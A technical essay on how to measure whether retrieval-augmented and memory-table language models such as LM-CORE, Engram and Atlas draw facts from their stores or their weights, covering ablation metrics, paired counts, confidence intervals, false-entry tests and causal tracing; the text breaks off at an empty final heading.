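*LM-CORE*, a 2022 model by Kaur and colleagues, is tiny by current standards, but it is a useful case because its designers drew a strong conclusion from the drop in accuracy. It retrieves up to eight facts from a database, each written as (entity, relation, value), and places them beside a sentence with a missing word. With RoBERTa-base as its backbone and facts from Wikidata, it filled in 41.69% of the missing words in LAMA correctly. (Another table in the paper has 41.96%, which looks like a misprint.) With random facts instead of relevant ones, it scored 19.51%, compared with 20.46% for RoBERTa-base alone.

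Kaur and colleagues concluded that the model "exclusively accesses external knowledge to answer queries correctly". Taken literally, this conflicts with the residual score. Retention is 47%, and random facts can hardly have supplied those answers. Offloading is only 5%, so the backbone still held almost as much knowledge as it did before the database was added. In their next sentence, they acknowledge that the model can fall back on its parameters when the retrieved facts are irrelevant, and they count it as a merit that training had not erased RoBERTa's knowledge.

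They may have meant a narrower claim, that the model takes its answer from relevant facts when they are present. The test can't establish this, because the backbone can answer roughly a fifth of the questions without the store. For those questions, telling the two sources apart requires putting false entries in the store.

The weights lost little knowledge, which is unsurprising because the model started as a fully trained RoBERTa-base and trained for only 1,000 more steps. Because of those extra steps, the original RoBERTa-base is not quite a matched storeless model. A better match would have trained for the same 1,000 steps on the same sentences without the retrieved facts. It might have scored higher than 20.46%, since those sentences come from Wikipedia and their missing words are the kind of names that LAMA tests.

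The results for the four parts of LAMA show something that the average hides.

| Part of LAMA | $A$ | $R$ | $B$ | Retention | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 20.56 | 9.05 | 5.35 | 44% | −69% |
| T-REx (general facts) | 54.11 | 22.74 | 24.21 | 42% | 6% |
| SQuAD (facts from reading passages) | 15.73 | 13.99 | 12.94 | 89% | −8% |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 18.38 | 16.92 | 18.47 | 92% | 8% |

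Retention is about twice as high on the last two parts as on the first two because $A$ is barely above what the backbone can do alone on those parts. They test common sense, and the database holds few facts of that sort, so high retention there doesn't show that the model is bypassing the database.

Google-RE has a similar but more extreme problem. This copy of Wikidata contains no dates. With the database on, the model got 0.38% of birth dates right, less than plain RoBERTa-base's 1.85%. The version with a different database, which does have dates, got 46.33%. Averaging in a relation the store doesn't cover lowers $A$, which makes the model look less reliant on the store than it is for the facts the store covers.

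This can be fixed by computing the measures only on questions for which the store returned the right answer. Zhao and colleagues' scores need the same correction. When they inspected 50 T-REx lookups by hand, 64% were exact matches, and in 10% the entry was missing from the database. Some of the right answers behind their 58.1% accuracy with the database on must therefore have come from the backbone.

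The negative offloading on Google-RE means that the backbone did better after training with the database than before, even though its input now contained random facts. The extra training may have taught it some of the facts being tested, or only to answer with a place when the sentence calls for one, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Question by question

Averages also conceal which questions the model got right. $A$ and $R$ come from the same questions, so each question falls into one of four groups. Take two imaginary models that answer 1,000 questions each:

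| With the store on | With the store off | Likely reason | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The backbone holds the fact; with the store on, the answer could come from either place | 370 | 230 |
| Right | Wrong | The answer needed the store, or the ablation disrupted recall | 210 | 350 |
| Wrong | Right | The store misled the backbone | 10 | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither supplied the answer | 410 | 270 |

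Both models score 58% with the store and 38% without it, so both have a retention of 66%. But with the store off, Model X still correctly answers 64% of the questions it got right with the store on, while Model Y correctly answers only 40%. Model Y depends on its store for far more questions. Its average accuracy doesn't show this because switching the store off also corrects 150 answers that the store had made wrong.

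The reason is that the drop fixes only a difference between two groups. If $n_{10}$ is the number of questions that are right with the store on and wrong with it off, $n_{01}$ the number for which the reverse holds, and $n$ the total, then

$$A - R = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{n}.$$

Turning the database off can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes offset each other in the average accuracy. The published T-REx averages for the 382-million-parameter model are therefore compatible with anywhere from 19.6% to 58.1% of the questions changing from right to wrong. The upper end is absurd, since the backbone alone would have to answer correctly only questions that the model gets wrong with the database on, but the averages alone don't exclude it.

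The store could realistically spoil some questions, because a lookup can return the wrong fact. In one of the sample biographies from Zhao and colleagues, the model looked up the year Itakura joined his club, and the database returned the club's name, presumably because that was the closest match. The model ignored this and wrote "2013". When a wrong match has the right form, such as the birth date of somebody with a similar name, the form doesn't reveal the error, and the model may well copy it.

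A paired table also shows which questions are worth retesting with false entries in the store, namely those the model answers correctly whether the store is on or off. The model would still answer these questions correctly if their entries were deleted from the store.

Raeesi and Roed object that a single drop on FactScore can't show where a surviving answer came from. In their audit, they therefore ran every prompt with the full database as well as in the two deletion tests, and recorded what the database returned so they could trace an answer back to an entry.

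With retrieval off, the model was right in about 13 cases, or 0.11%. With the full database, it gave the exact answer 33% to 46% of the time, depending on the database. Retention is therefore around 0.3%, compared with 66% on T-REx for a model of the same design. Trouble with direct questions can't fully explain the drop, because Raeesi and Roed also used prompts that the model only had to continue. It did best on these with the database on, scoring about 57% on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, but still scored close to zero with retrieval off.

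They conclude that the model behaves much like one that never saw the facts. That may be true, but without a value of $B$ we can't tell whether the database is the reason. If a standard model of the same size also scored close to zero on these prompts, there would be no offloading to measure. If it scored, say, 30%, and still did so on prompts where the other model's output was fluent but wrong, the evidence for offloading would be much stronger than anything in the FactScore or T-REx results.

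### Attaching an interval

A different sample of questions would have given somewhat different scores. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, a range built so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the drop between two runs on the same questions, the interval is approximately

$$(A - R) \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,n_{10} + n_{01} - \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n}\,}.$$

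Questions with the same outcome in both runs don't widen the margin of error. The drop is 20 ± 2.6 points for Model X and 20 ± 4.2 points for Model Y, whose margin is wider because more of its answers change. A formula that treated the two runs as separate samples would give a margin of 4.3 points for both models and lose the precision that pairing adds for Model X.

The version of T-REx that Zhao and colleagues used has 11,615 questions, so its intervals are narrow. The margin of error on the 19.6-point drop is between 0.7 and 1.8 points, though the exact value can't be calculated without the paired counts. Offloading is about 26%, give or take 2 points, if the two models' scores are treated as independent. Question sampling is evidently not the main concern on T-REx.

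The FactScore results are less certain because Zhao and colleagues used only 100 biographies. At about 33 claims each, that is some 3,300 claims per model. If the claims were independent, the gap of 1.2 points between the standard model and the ablated one would be uncertain by about 1.7 points, so the true gap could be zero. But the claims aren't independent, because a model that mistakes a footballer for an album gets nearly everything after that wrong. The uncertainty therefore depends more on the number of people than on the number of claims. If we assume a plausible standard deviation of 15 points for the scores of single biographies, the uncertainty is about 4.2 points, or 30 percentage points of offloading. All four of the gaps on FactScore, from −4.2 to 4.0, would then be consistent with no offloading.

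The earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that the 1.2-point gap is fragile. Without FactScore's usual penalty for short biographies, the 382-million-parameter standard model's score rises from 14.0% to 16.6%, a change more than twice as large as the gap.

The ratios have no simple exact formula for an interval, so the easiest method is the bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is the same size, then recomputes the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results serve as the interval. Each draw has to keep all the answers to a question together, from the model with its store on, the model with its store off, and the storeless model. For biographies, the researcher draws people instead of questions and keeps all the claims about each person together. If the floor is an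 estimate, it should also be recomputed in each round. When $B$ is close to $C$, some rounds will divide by a number near zero and the interval will be very wide, which is the correct result when the ordinary model has learned almost none of the tested facts.

None of this covers differences between training runs. Two networks with the same design and training text but different random starting weights will not learn exactly the same facts. Offloading compares two separately trained networks, so this variation enters it twice, whereas retention involves only one network. Measuring the variation requires training each model several times, which is affordable at a few hundred million parameters but rarely at the size of commercial models.

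## What fails and what survives when a built-in memory is suppressed

Researchers can't tell what a learned lookup table does just by reading its contents, so they infer it largely from what fails when they suppress the table. Cheng and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran this test on Engram, a built-in memory they developed and published in January 2026. Engram uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up entries in the table, and a gate sets how much of the retrieved vector enters the backbone. The 27-billion-parameter version, Engram-27B, does this at layers 2 and 15 of 30.

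Cheng and colleagues also trained a closely matched comparison model without a table, which few published ablations have. Both models are mixtures of experts: each layer contains many small networks (experts) and runs only a few of them for any one token. The comparison model has 72 experts to select from in each layer. Engram-27B has 55, and the parameters this saves are used for the table. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

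### Facts collapse, reading survives

With the table's output suppressed and the backbone unchanged, the model retained between 29% (on TriviaQA) and 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks. On reading comprehension tests, which put a passage in the prompt, it retained between 81% and 93% (on the Chinese test C3).

The TriviaQA result alone could mean that the model lost access to facts or that it stopped working properly. A broken model would also fail to answer questions about a passage in its prompt, so the reading results, which serve as a control, make a general breakdown unlikely. They also suggest that the backbone can find and use information in the prompt without much help from the table.

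The control is imperfect because TriviaQA requires the model to write the exact answer, while C3 only requires it to pick an option, so guessing raises the C3 score. If guessing alone would score 25%, subtracting that from the C3 scores raises the share lost from 7% to about 12%, which is still far below the 71% lost on TriviaQA. A model that had trouble writing names could also do well on C3. A closer control would use the TriviaQA questions, add a passage containing the answer to the prompt, and keep the same scoring rule.

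Cheng and colleagues set aside tasks that mix several abilities because a lower score on them wouldn't show what the table had contributed. To solve a mathematical word problem, for example, a model has to understand the text, recall a method and carry out several steps, each of which depends on the one before. A small disturbance at any point can spoil the answer.

This choice is reasonable, but it probably exaggerates the contrast. Cheng and colleagues describe factual questions and reading comprehension as the extremes of a spectrum, so other tasks presumably fall between them. The choice also leaves out the tasks on which the table helps most. Engram-27B beat the comparison model by 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but by only 1.9 points on TriviaQA.

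### A drop of 36 points and a gain of 2

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the collapse on factual questions that the table is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge". The comparison model helps test this claim. The suppressed scores below are estimates from the published retention figures, and the differences are found by subtraction.

| | TriviaQA | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 50.7 | 63.6 |
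| Engram-27B, table suppressed | about 14.7 | about 59.1 |
| Comparison model without a table | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Drop when the table is suppressed | 36.0 | 4.5 |
| Gain from having the table | 1.9 | 3.5 |

(The table assumes that Engram-27B is the version they suppressed. Their account of the test refers only to "the model". A larger version, Engram-40B, scored 51.8 on TriviaQA, so the drop would be about 37 points if they used that one.)

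Suppressing the Engram table lowers the TriviaQA score by 36 points, about 19 times as much as having the table raises it. The suppressed model retains 29% of its score and gets about 15% of the questions right, while the comparison model without Engram got 48.8%. The drop therefore measures how much this particular backbone depends on its table, not how well a model without one would do. On C3, the table brought a larger gain than on TriviaQA, although the backbone hardly depends on it there.

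The small gain on TriviaQA is consistent with the table holding most of the facts. The two models are the same size, so Engram-27B may store in its table the facts that the comparison model stores in its extra experts, and moving facts wouldn't by itself raise the score. By the offloading measure, with a guessing floor of zero, the backbone lacks about 70% of the knowledge stored in the comparison model.

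Part of that 70% drop could be due to the backbone's smaller size. Without the table, Engram-27B has about 21 billion parameters, and a model of that size trained on its own might score somewhat below 48.8%. But Cheng and colleagues also trained a 4.1-billion-parameter model without a table or experts, and it scored 33.0% on TriviaQA. The suppressed backbone has five times as many parameters and scored less than half as much, so its size can't be the main explanation. Either it learned few facts because the table held them, or it holds facts that it can't use when the table is off.

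### Facts, or the names that lead to them

The second possibility is serious because Engram's gate opens widest at the ends of names and set phrases. In the question "Where was Alexander the Great born?", the table might supply the birthplace at "Great", or it might only help the backbone identify which Alexander the question is about. If the birthplace is stored in the weights of later layers, the backbone has to identify Alexander before it can retrieve the birthplace. Suppressing the table would then make the model answer wrongly even though its weights still held the fact.

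Other results in the paper suggest that the table does help with recognition. Cheng and colleagues measured how similarly the layers of the two models represent names, using the hidden states at each name's last token. Layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of the comparison model. With the table's help, the backbone seems to develop its representation of a name several layers earlier, so it may never have learned to build such representations well by itself.

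Experiments with the table's position also suggest that the table mainly handles names and phrases before the backbone uses several layers to process them. In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful at deeper layers. But this result is also compatible with a table that supplies facts early.

A reading comprehension test can't rule out that the model has lost its ability to recognise names. If a passage states that Alexander the Great was born in Pella, the model can match the name in the question to the name in the passage and copy the place without knowing who Alexander was. A model that no longer recognised names could therefore pass this control and still fail on TriviaQA.

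Training the suppressed model briefly on text that contains the names but not the tested facts could separate the two explanations. The backbone could then relearn to recognise the names by itself. If many of the right answers came back, the facts must already have been in the backbone. If they didn't, the claim that the table held the facts would be much stronger.

### The same test on newer models

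Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, repeated the suppression on two more recent models, as part of a study on compressing lookup tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram tables at layers 2 and 15, like Engram-27B, but also looks up sequences of four tokens. Its tables take up 40% of the model's file. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has one similar table at layer 2. Setting every row to zero had these effects:

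| Benchmark | DeepSeek: full score and drop | Retention | Qwen: full score and drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (often about obscure subjects) | 52.4, −36.8 | 30% | 39.6, −12.9 | 67% |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7, −9.3 | 71% | 32.9, −5.2 | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8, −14.4 | 83% | 75.4, −9.7 | 87% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5, −8.1 | 91% | 88.8, −4.5 | 95% |

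With its table suppressed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash retains 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% in the January test. The table is the main source of the model's factual knowledge only for obscure subjects, if at all. A likely reason is that the newer model saw popular facts so often in training that its backbone learned them too, though the two models also differ in other ways. Because the effect of suppression depends on the model and the questions, no single retention figure describes Engram in general.

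Chen and colleagues report that without its tables, the DeepSeek model still wrote well-formed answers, but they contained wrong facts. This is further evidence against a general breakdown, from written answers rather than multiple choice. Neither model has a matched model without a store, so the drops measure dependence on the store but not its benefit. In the January models, the gain on PopQA was only 0.2 points.

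Chen and colleagues also damaged the tables less severely, by compressing each number to about one bit. This lowered the DeepSeek model's PopQA score by 3.9 points. The loss was 6.2 points on the quarter of questions whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 1.5 points on the quarter with the most. (The pattern was less regular in the Qwen model, where the second-least-viewed quarter lost most.) Compression that affected only the gates did not measurably lower the score, while compression that affected only the content they admit lowered it by 4.0 points. The errors therefore came from the content itself, not from how much of it the gates admitted.

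One of the paper's examples is the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The intact model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, while the model with compressed tables answered Ellen Gilchrist, another novelist. The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The damaged model evidently still processed the question as asking for a writer, but we can't tell from its answer whether it failed to identify the book or identified it but failed to retrieve the author. For such an obscure title, these two failures may differ little, since a vector that identifies the book could consist largely of the information that Burgess wrote it.

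The gates also help explain why reading survives. Chen and colleagues counted how often the model would look up each row on a large sample of ordinary text. In the PopQA prompts, rows looked up more than 1,000 times in that sample accounted for 32% of the two-token lookups at layer 2, but for only an estimated 3.8% of what those two-token lookups added to the backbone. Common phrases therefore get little from the table even when it is on, so suppressing it changes little at those positions.

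### A memory that brought no gain in recall

Niu's small networks are a more extreme case of models that depend on a memory without benefiting from it. Niu generated about 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation, and trained networks to answer questions about them. The backbone has three layers, which it runs four times in a row, reading a shared memory after each of the first three passes. Some questions require a single fact. Others require two, such as "Where does Anna's sister work?", where the network has to identify the sister first.

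Niu tested five networks on 4,000 single facts from the training data. Without the memory's output, average recall fell from 99.8% to 33%. Chance recall is about 0.05%, so the backbones did hold many facts. All five networks had the same design, but the standard deviation between them was 12 points, so the division of facts between backbone and memory varied considerably from one training run to the next.

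Networks without a memory recalled as many facts as networks with their memory intact. Niu interprets the lower recall of the backbones alone as offloading, but bases the main conclusion on how much each network's recall drops when its memory is suppressed, not on the comparison between the two kinds of network. This is sensible because the networks differ in size. The test also can't show a benefit from the memory when both kinds answer almost everything correctly.

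On a harder test, the networks with memory learned to answer new two-fact questions sooner, but Niu attributes most of this advantage to their larger size. They began to answer these questions after 45,000–65,000 training steps, compared with 230,000–245,000 for the networks without memory. When Niu matched the sizes, the networks with memory needed about 166,000 steps and those without about 146,000. The memory's clearest advantage was in editing. Once an edit to a single fact had succeeded, the answers to two-fact questions that depended on it usually changed to match.

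Zeroing the router, which picks among the memory's experts, cut recall to 1.3%, although the router has only 98,304 parameters, or about 0.15% of the memory. With its weights at zero, the router gives every expert the same score whatever the question, so the network can no longer find the right one. The drop in recall therefore doesn't mean that the router stored nearly all the facts. Engram's table could have a similar role for some facts: if the backbone needs the table to recognise a name, suppressing the table can block recall of facts stored elsewhere.

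The recall of 2.0% with the experts zeroed is harder to explain. Niu points out that zeroing the experts leaves the router in place, whereas the 33% was measured with the whole memory's output removed. But a zeroed expert should output nothing, so the backbone should have received the same input in both tests. Something else must have differed, perhaps a constant that the module still added to the hidden state.

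### Why mixed tasks are hard to interpret

Niu also deleted random parts of the experts, and the results show how misleading a mixed task can be.

| Share of expert parameters deleted | Single facts recalled | New two-fact questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |

After losing a quarter of their parameters, the networks still recalled nearly every fact. Their score on two-fact questions fell to 52.4%, though it would have stayed close to 80% if those questions required only two successful recalls. The damage seems to have left the retrieved information good enough to answer a direct question but harder to use in a second step.

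Mixed tasks can fail long before simple recall does, so someone who tested only the two-fact questions might conclude that a quarter of the damage to the memory had erased about a third of the knowledge. This supports Cheng and colleagues' decision to leave mixed tasks aside when asking where facts are stored. It is also a reason to test such tasks separately when asking how well a model will work without its memory.

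### Answers repaired and answers spoiled

A memory can also do harm while working as designed. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added Engram modules to two already trained language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them on biology laboratory procedures and chemistry problems. Since the models had learned their facts before the memory was added, comparing them with and without it mainly measures the memory's benefit.

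The benefit was uneven. The memory raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53%, but did not change its accuracy at spotting errors in protocols (56%) or ordering their steps (22%). On one test of molecular structure, its accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, although scores varied enough between runs that some of the drop could be noise. The largest loss came when Bi and colleagues combined the memory with LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Qwen3-8B scored 60% on the protocol questions with LoRA alone and 39% with both.

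Bi and colleagues then grouped the questions by how the model without memory had handled them. On chemistry problems where it had reasoned incorrectly, switching the memory on raised the score by 4.7 points. They also grouped questions by whether repeated attempts gave consistent answers. In these groups, the memory raised the biology scores by 2.1 and 1.8 points and lowered the chemistry scores by 4.5 and 3.8 points. The 4.7-point gain may not be entirely due to the memory, because a model that failed on a set of questions will often do a little better on a second attempt, with or without a memory.

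They also built a rule that uses features of each question to decide when to switch the memory on. In all the comparisons they show, the rule did better than switching the memory on at random for the same share of questions. This suggests that some of the gains and losses are predictable, but the chemistry tasks shown are the ones where the rule had the largest advantage.

Qwen2.5-7B's score at spotting errors stayed at 56%, which could mean that the memory had no effect, or that it corrected some answers and made just as many others wrong.

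The position of the memory also affects performance. For Qwen2.5-7B, a memory in layers 27 and 28 gave the best results at spotting errors, while one in layers 15 and 16 gave the best results on protocol questions. The protocol result counts only answers that the scoring program could read, and the middle layers produced fewer of these. The model put steps in order best with no memory. Cheng and colleagues suppressed all of Engram's output at once, which can't show whether its two layers serve different functions. Suppressing the output at layers 2 and 15 separately would be a simple addition to the test and could show this.

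## Testing with false entries when the weights also hold the answer

A store ablation measures what a model can do without its store, which may differ from what the model does when the store is available. If the store and the weights both hold Napoleon's date of birth, the model could read the date from the store every time and still answer correctly with the store off. It would then look as if the model never used the store.

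### Two models with the same drop

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both get 80 right with the store on and 60 right with it off, and those 60 are among the 80. With the store on, Model A takes all 80 answers from it, and uses its weights only when the store returns nothing. Model B gets the same 60 answers from its weights whether the store is on or off, and reads the store only for the other 20.

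| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the store on | 80 | 80 |
| Right with the store off | 60 | 60 |
| Drop | 20 | 20 |
| Retention | 75% | 75% |
| Right answers that change if the entries are false | about 80 | about 20 |

Comparing the two runs question by question doesn't tell the models apart, because the same 60 answers survive in both models and the same 20 don't. However, corrections to the store reach all 80 of Model A's answers but only 20 of Model B's, since Model B bypasses the store for the other 60.

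Most real models probably lie somewhere in between. Let $f$ be the share of the 60 surviving answers that come from the store when it is on. The drop is 20 whatever the value of $f$, while the number of answers that false entries change is

$$20 + 60f.$$

The ablation therefore gives only a range, from 20 to 80. To find $f$, a researcher has to change what the store returns instead of removing it. For example, the researcher can add a counterfactual entry that gives Napoleon's date of birth as February 12, 1809, and check whether the model answers with that date.

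This gap can be large. In LM-CORE, Kaur and colleagues' model, nearly half of the right answers could have come from either the knowledge store or the weights.

### Compensation after a lesion

Later layers of the backbone might also compensate for a missing store by providing part of what the store's output used to contribute. The evidence for this comes from lesions to ordinary layers.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top-scoring next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, the total effect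 was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, because the replacement also removes information that later layers might need.

Later layers compensated for a lesion to an attention layer. Another attention layer contributed more to the preferred token's score than it had in the intact network, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For lesions in the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so the measured drop was less than a third of what the layer had been contributing.

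McGrath and colleagues describe the first reaction with a toy formula. Let $x$ be a component's contribution, $u$ its normal value, and $y$ the output:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(This $f$ is a function, not the share above.) If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, the backup supplies $u$ and the output stays the same, as with Model A. But if the researcher inserts a false value $x'$, the output becomes $x' + u$, so the false value changes the output even though removing $x$ didn't.

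Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the model McGrath and colleagues used was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that can work without one, but they have not tested this.

Some compensation happens even when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the hidden state. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Suppressing a component in such a network also removes the correction that would have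 followed it, so the hidden state may change by less than the size of the removed contribution.

Neither study involved a store. Engram's tables add their output to the hidden state much as an ordinary layer does, so later layers could plausibly compensate for their removal too, though this is an inference. Such compensation would make the drop too small. Disruption makes it too large, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

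### Swapping the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed entity substitution, the standard way to make false entries, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They take a question whose answer is a name, date or number, find a passage that contains the answer, and replace every mention of the answer with something else of the same type. One altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. A model that follows this passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought in World War I, but the model in their example gave the original answer, "Germany".

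They count only questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of these on which it keeps the original answer after the swap, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio distinguishes Model A from Model B in the example with 100 questions, which no ablation could do. It is $0/(0+80)$, or 0%, for Model A and $60/(60+20)$, or 75%, for Model B.

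Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a language model that writes out its answers, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. On questions from its own training set, its memorisation ratio was 29.5%. On new questions whose answers had also appeared in training it was 27.1%, and on new questions with unfamiliar answers it was only 1.5%. The model evidently could follow a false passage, and mostly failed to do so when it had learned the answer beforehand. Model size also mattered: on the questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. (It also rose when the retriever used in training was poor.)

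The formula leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute, and there can be many. The T5 model kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. At 20%, a ratio of 29.5% would mean it gave the substitute about 48% of the time and something else about 32% of the time. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 such answers and found that nearly half were made up, with no basis in the passage. A fifth were really the original or the substitute in a different form, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which the strict scoring had missed.

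A control experiment replaced the answer in the passage with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The passage remained true, yet at least 15% of the time the model gave an answer that matched neither name. Some answers therefore change merely because the passage has changed, so in tests with false entries, only an answer that matches the false entry is good evidence that the model took it from the entry.

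A model's design can also cause a low ratio. Longpre and colleagues tested a reader that can only copy a span of text from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero because the passage no longer contained the original answer. It still gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time.

It is therefore better to report all three counts. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly both with and without its store, and false entries then produce 30 answers that follow the store, 18 that stay the same and 12 that do neither. The memorisation ratio is $18/48$, or 38%. The share $f$ is at least 50%, and could be up to 70% if the last 12 answers also came from attempts to read the store.

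A model that keeps its original answer may still have read the false passage. On its training questions, the T5 model was less confident after the swap in 63% of the cases where it kept its answer. If the passage had made no difference, that figure should have been near 50%, so the passage seems to have affected the computation at least some of the time without changing the answer.

False entries are easiest to use with a fact database. The researcher changes one value, and the log shows whether the model requested it. If the model never makes the lookup, the answer can't follow the false value, and this too is bypass. In a document index, the researcher has to change every passage that states the fact, because otherwise the original answer could still come from the store. (Longpre and colleagues avoided this by handing the model a single passage, so their test covers reading but not retrieval.)

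A learned table like Engram has no readable entries to falsify. The nearest equivalent is to replace the vectors retrieved at the end of "Alexander the Great" with those for another king's name, and see whether the model gives that king's birthplace. If it does, the answer depends on the table's content, but the birthplace itself may still be stored in the backbone, because the swap may have changed which king the backbone recognises.

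### When a model has good reason to ignore the entry

A model that rejects a false entry may be relying on its weights sensibly. If a passage says the United Nations guards the gates of heaven, "Saint Peter" is the better answer, and a model that gives it doesn't necessarily ignore its store.

Longpre and colleagues tried such nonsensical swaps, replacing the answer with one of a different type. When they put a name or place where a date or number belonged, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. It followed the passage more readily when the original answer was a name or place. On questions with unfamiliar answers, the memorisation ratio stayed low even for nonsensical swaps, since a model can hardly fall back on an answer it never learned. This makes it doubtful that plausibility alone explains the pattern.

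Even a substitute of the right type can be absurd. Taiwan, for example, is a place, but hardly a plausible enemy of the United States in 1917. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) therefore took its substitutes from two datasets that list alternative answers to the same questions, rather than using any entity of the right type. The best false entry for testing a store is one that someone could have entered by mistake or that could become true, such as a new head of a company. If the model still ignores the entry, implausibility is a much less likely explanation.

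### Tracing an answer through the network

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer inside the network. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, the method that Zhang and Nanda examined, applied to one hidden state $h$ at a time:

$$\text{indirect effect of } h = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{corrupted}).$$

In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a large effect at the last token of "Space Needle" suggests that the network uses the name to recall "Seattle" from its weights.

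Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, compared this effect with and without a passage that contained the answer. In Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, adding the passage reduced the average effect of the feed-forward blocks at that token from 0.2 to 0.0375 on 50 examples. They conclude that a model given a relevant passage makes minimal use of the knowledge stored in its weights.

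Part of the fall could come from the procedure. Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but both the subject and the passage when there was one. Restoring one hidden state will repair less when more of the prompt is corrupted. Their passages also contained the true answer, so the weights and the passage agreed. The test shows that recall from the subject contributes less when the answer is in the prompt, but not which source would determine the model's answer if the two disagreed.

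They also blocked the network's final position from attending to particular tokens. With a passage present, blocking the subject in the question lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%, and blocking the answer in the passage lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in the smaller Phi-2. However, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, attributes the 20% and 25% to blocking the subject when there was no passage, and reports a roughly tenfold fall in the tracing effect for Llama-2 instead of a fivefold one. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but its size is uncertain.

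A study of Atlas, a model trained together with its retriever, comes closer to the question of redundancy. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, kept only questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. These are the questions on which an ablation shows no drop. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind and measured

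$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}.$$

Atlas mostly shifted towards the false answer, so on these questions it behaved more like Model A than Model B, which an ablation would not have shown.

Farahani and Johansson used causal mediation analysis to find out how the false answer reached the output. They ran Atlas on the true passage but inserted one set of hidden states saved from the run with the false passage. If this change alone moves $Y$ towards the false answer, those hidden states carry the influence. The hidden states that had this effect were at the tokens of the answer in the passage, and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers contributed most to passing the information on.

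In another experiment, the researchers took passages with a false answer and added noise to the words that name the subject or the relation, such as "Sweden" or "capital". Noise in either kind of word affected whether Atlas copied the answer. Atlas seems to assess whether a passage is relevant before copying from it.

The model's assessment of a passage can be crude. Atlas answered "Milan" when asked for the capital of Sweden and given a passage stating that Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634. It gave the same answer, with a probability of 0.98, when the passage stated only that Milan became well known in Sweden. When the passage stated that Milan was the capital of Italy, it answered "Stockholm". A false entry can therefore fail to change the answer because of its wording, even in a model that usually follows its store.

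Most of these passages were single sentences built from templates, though Farahani and Johansson found similar patterns with passages that Atlas itself had retrieved. They don't claim the result extends to other models. Atlas had seen passages of varying quality throughout its training, and an off-the-shelf model that gets passages only in its prompt might behave differently.

### Facts that resist the evidence

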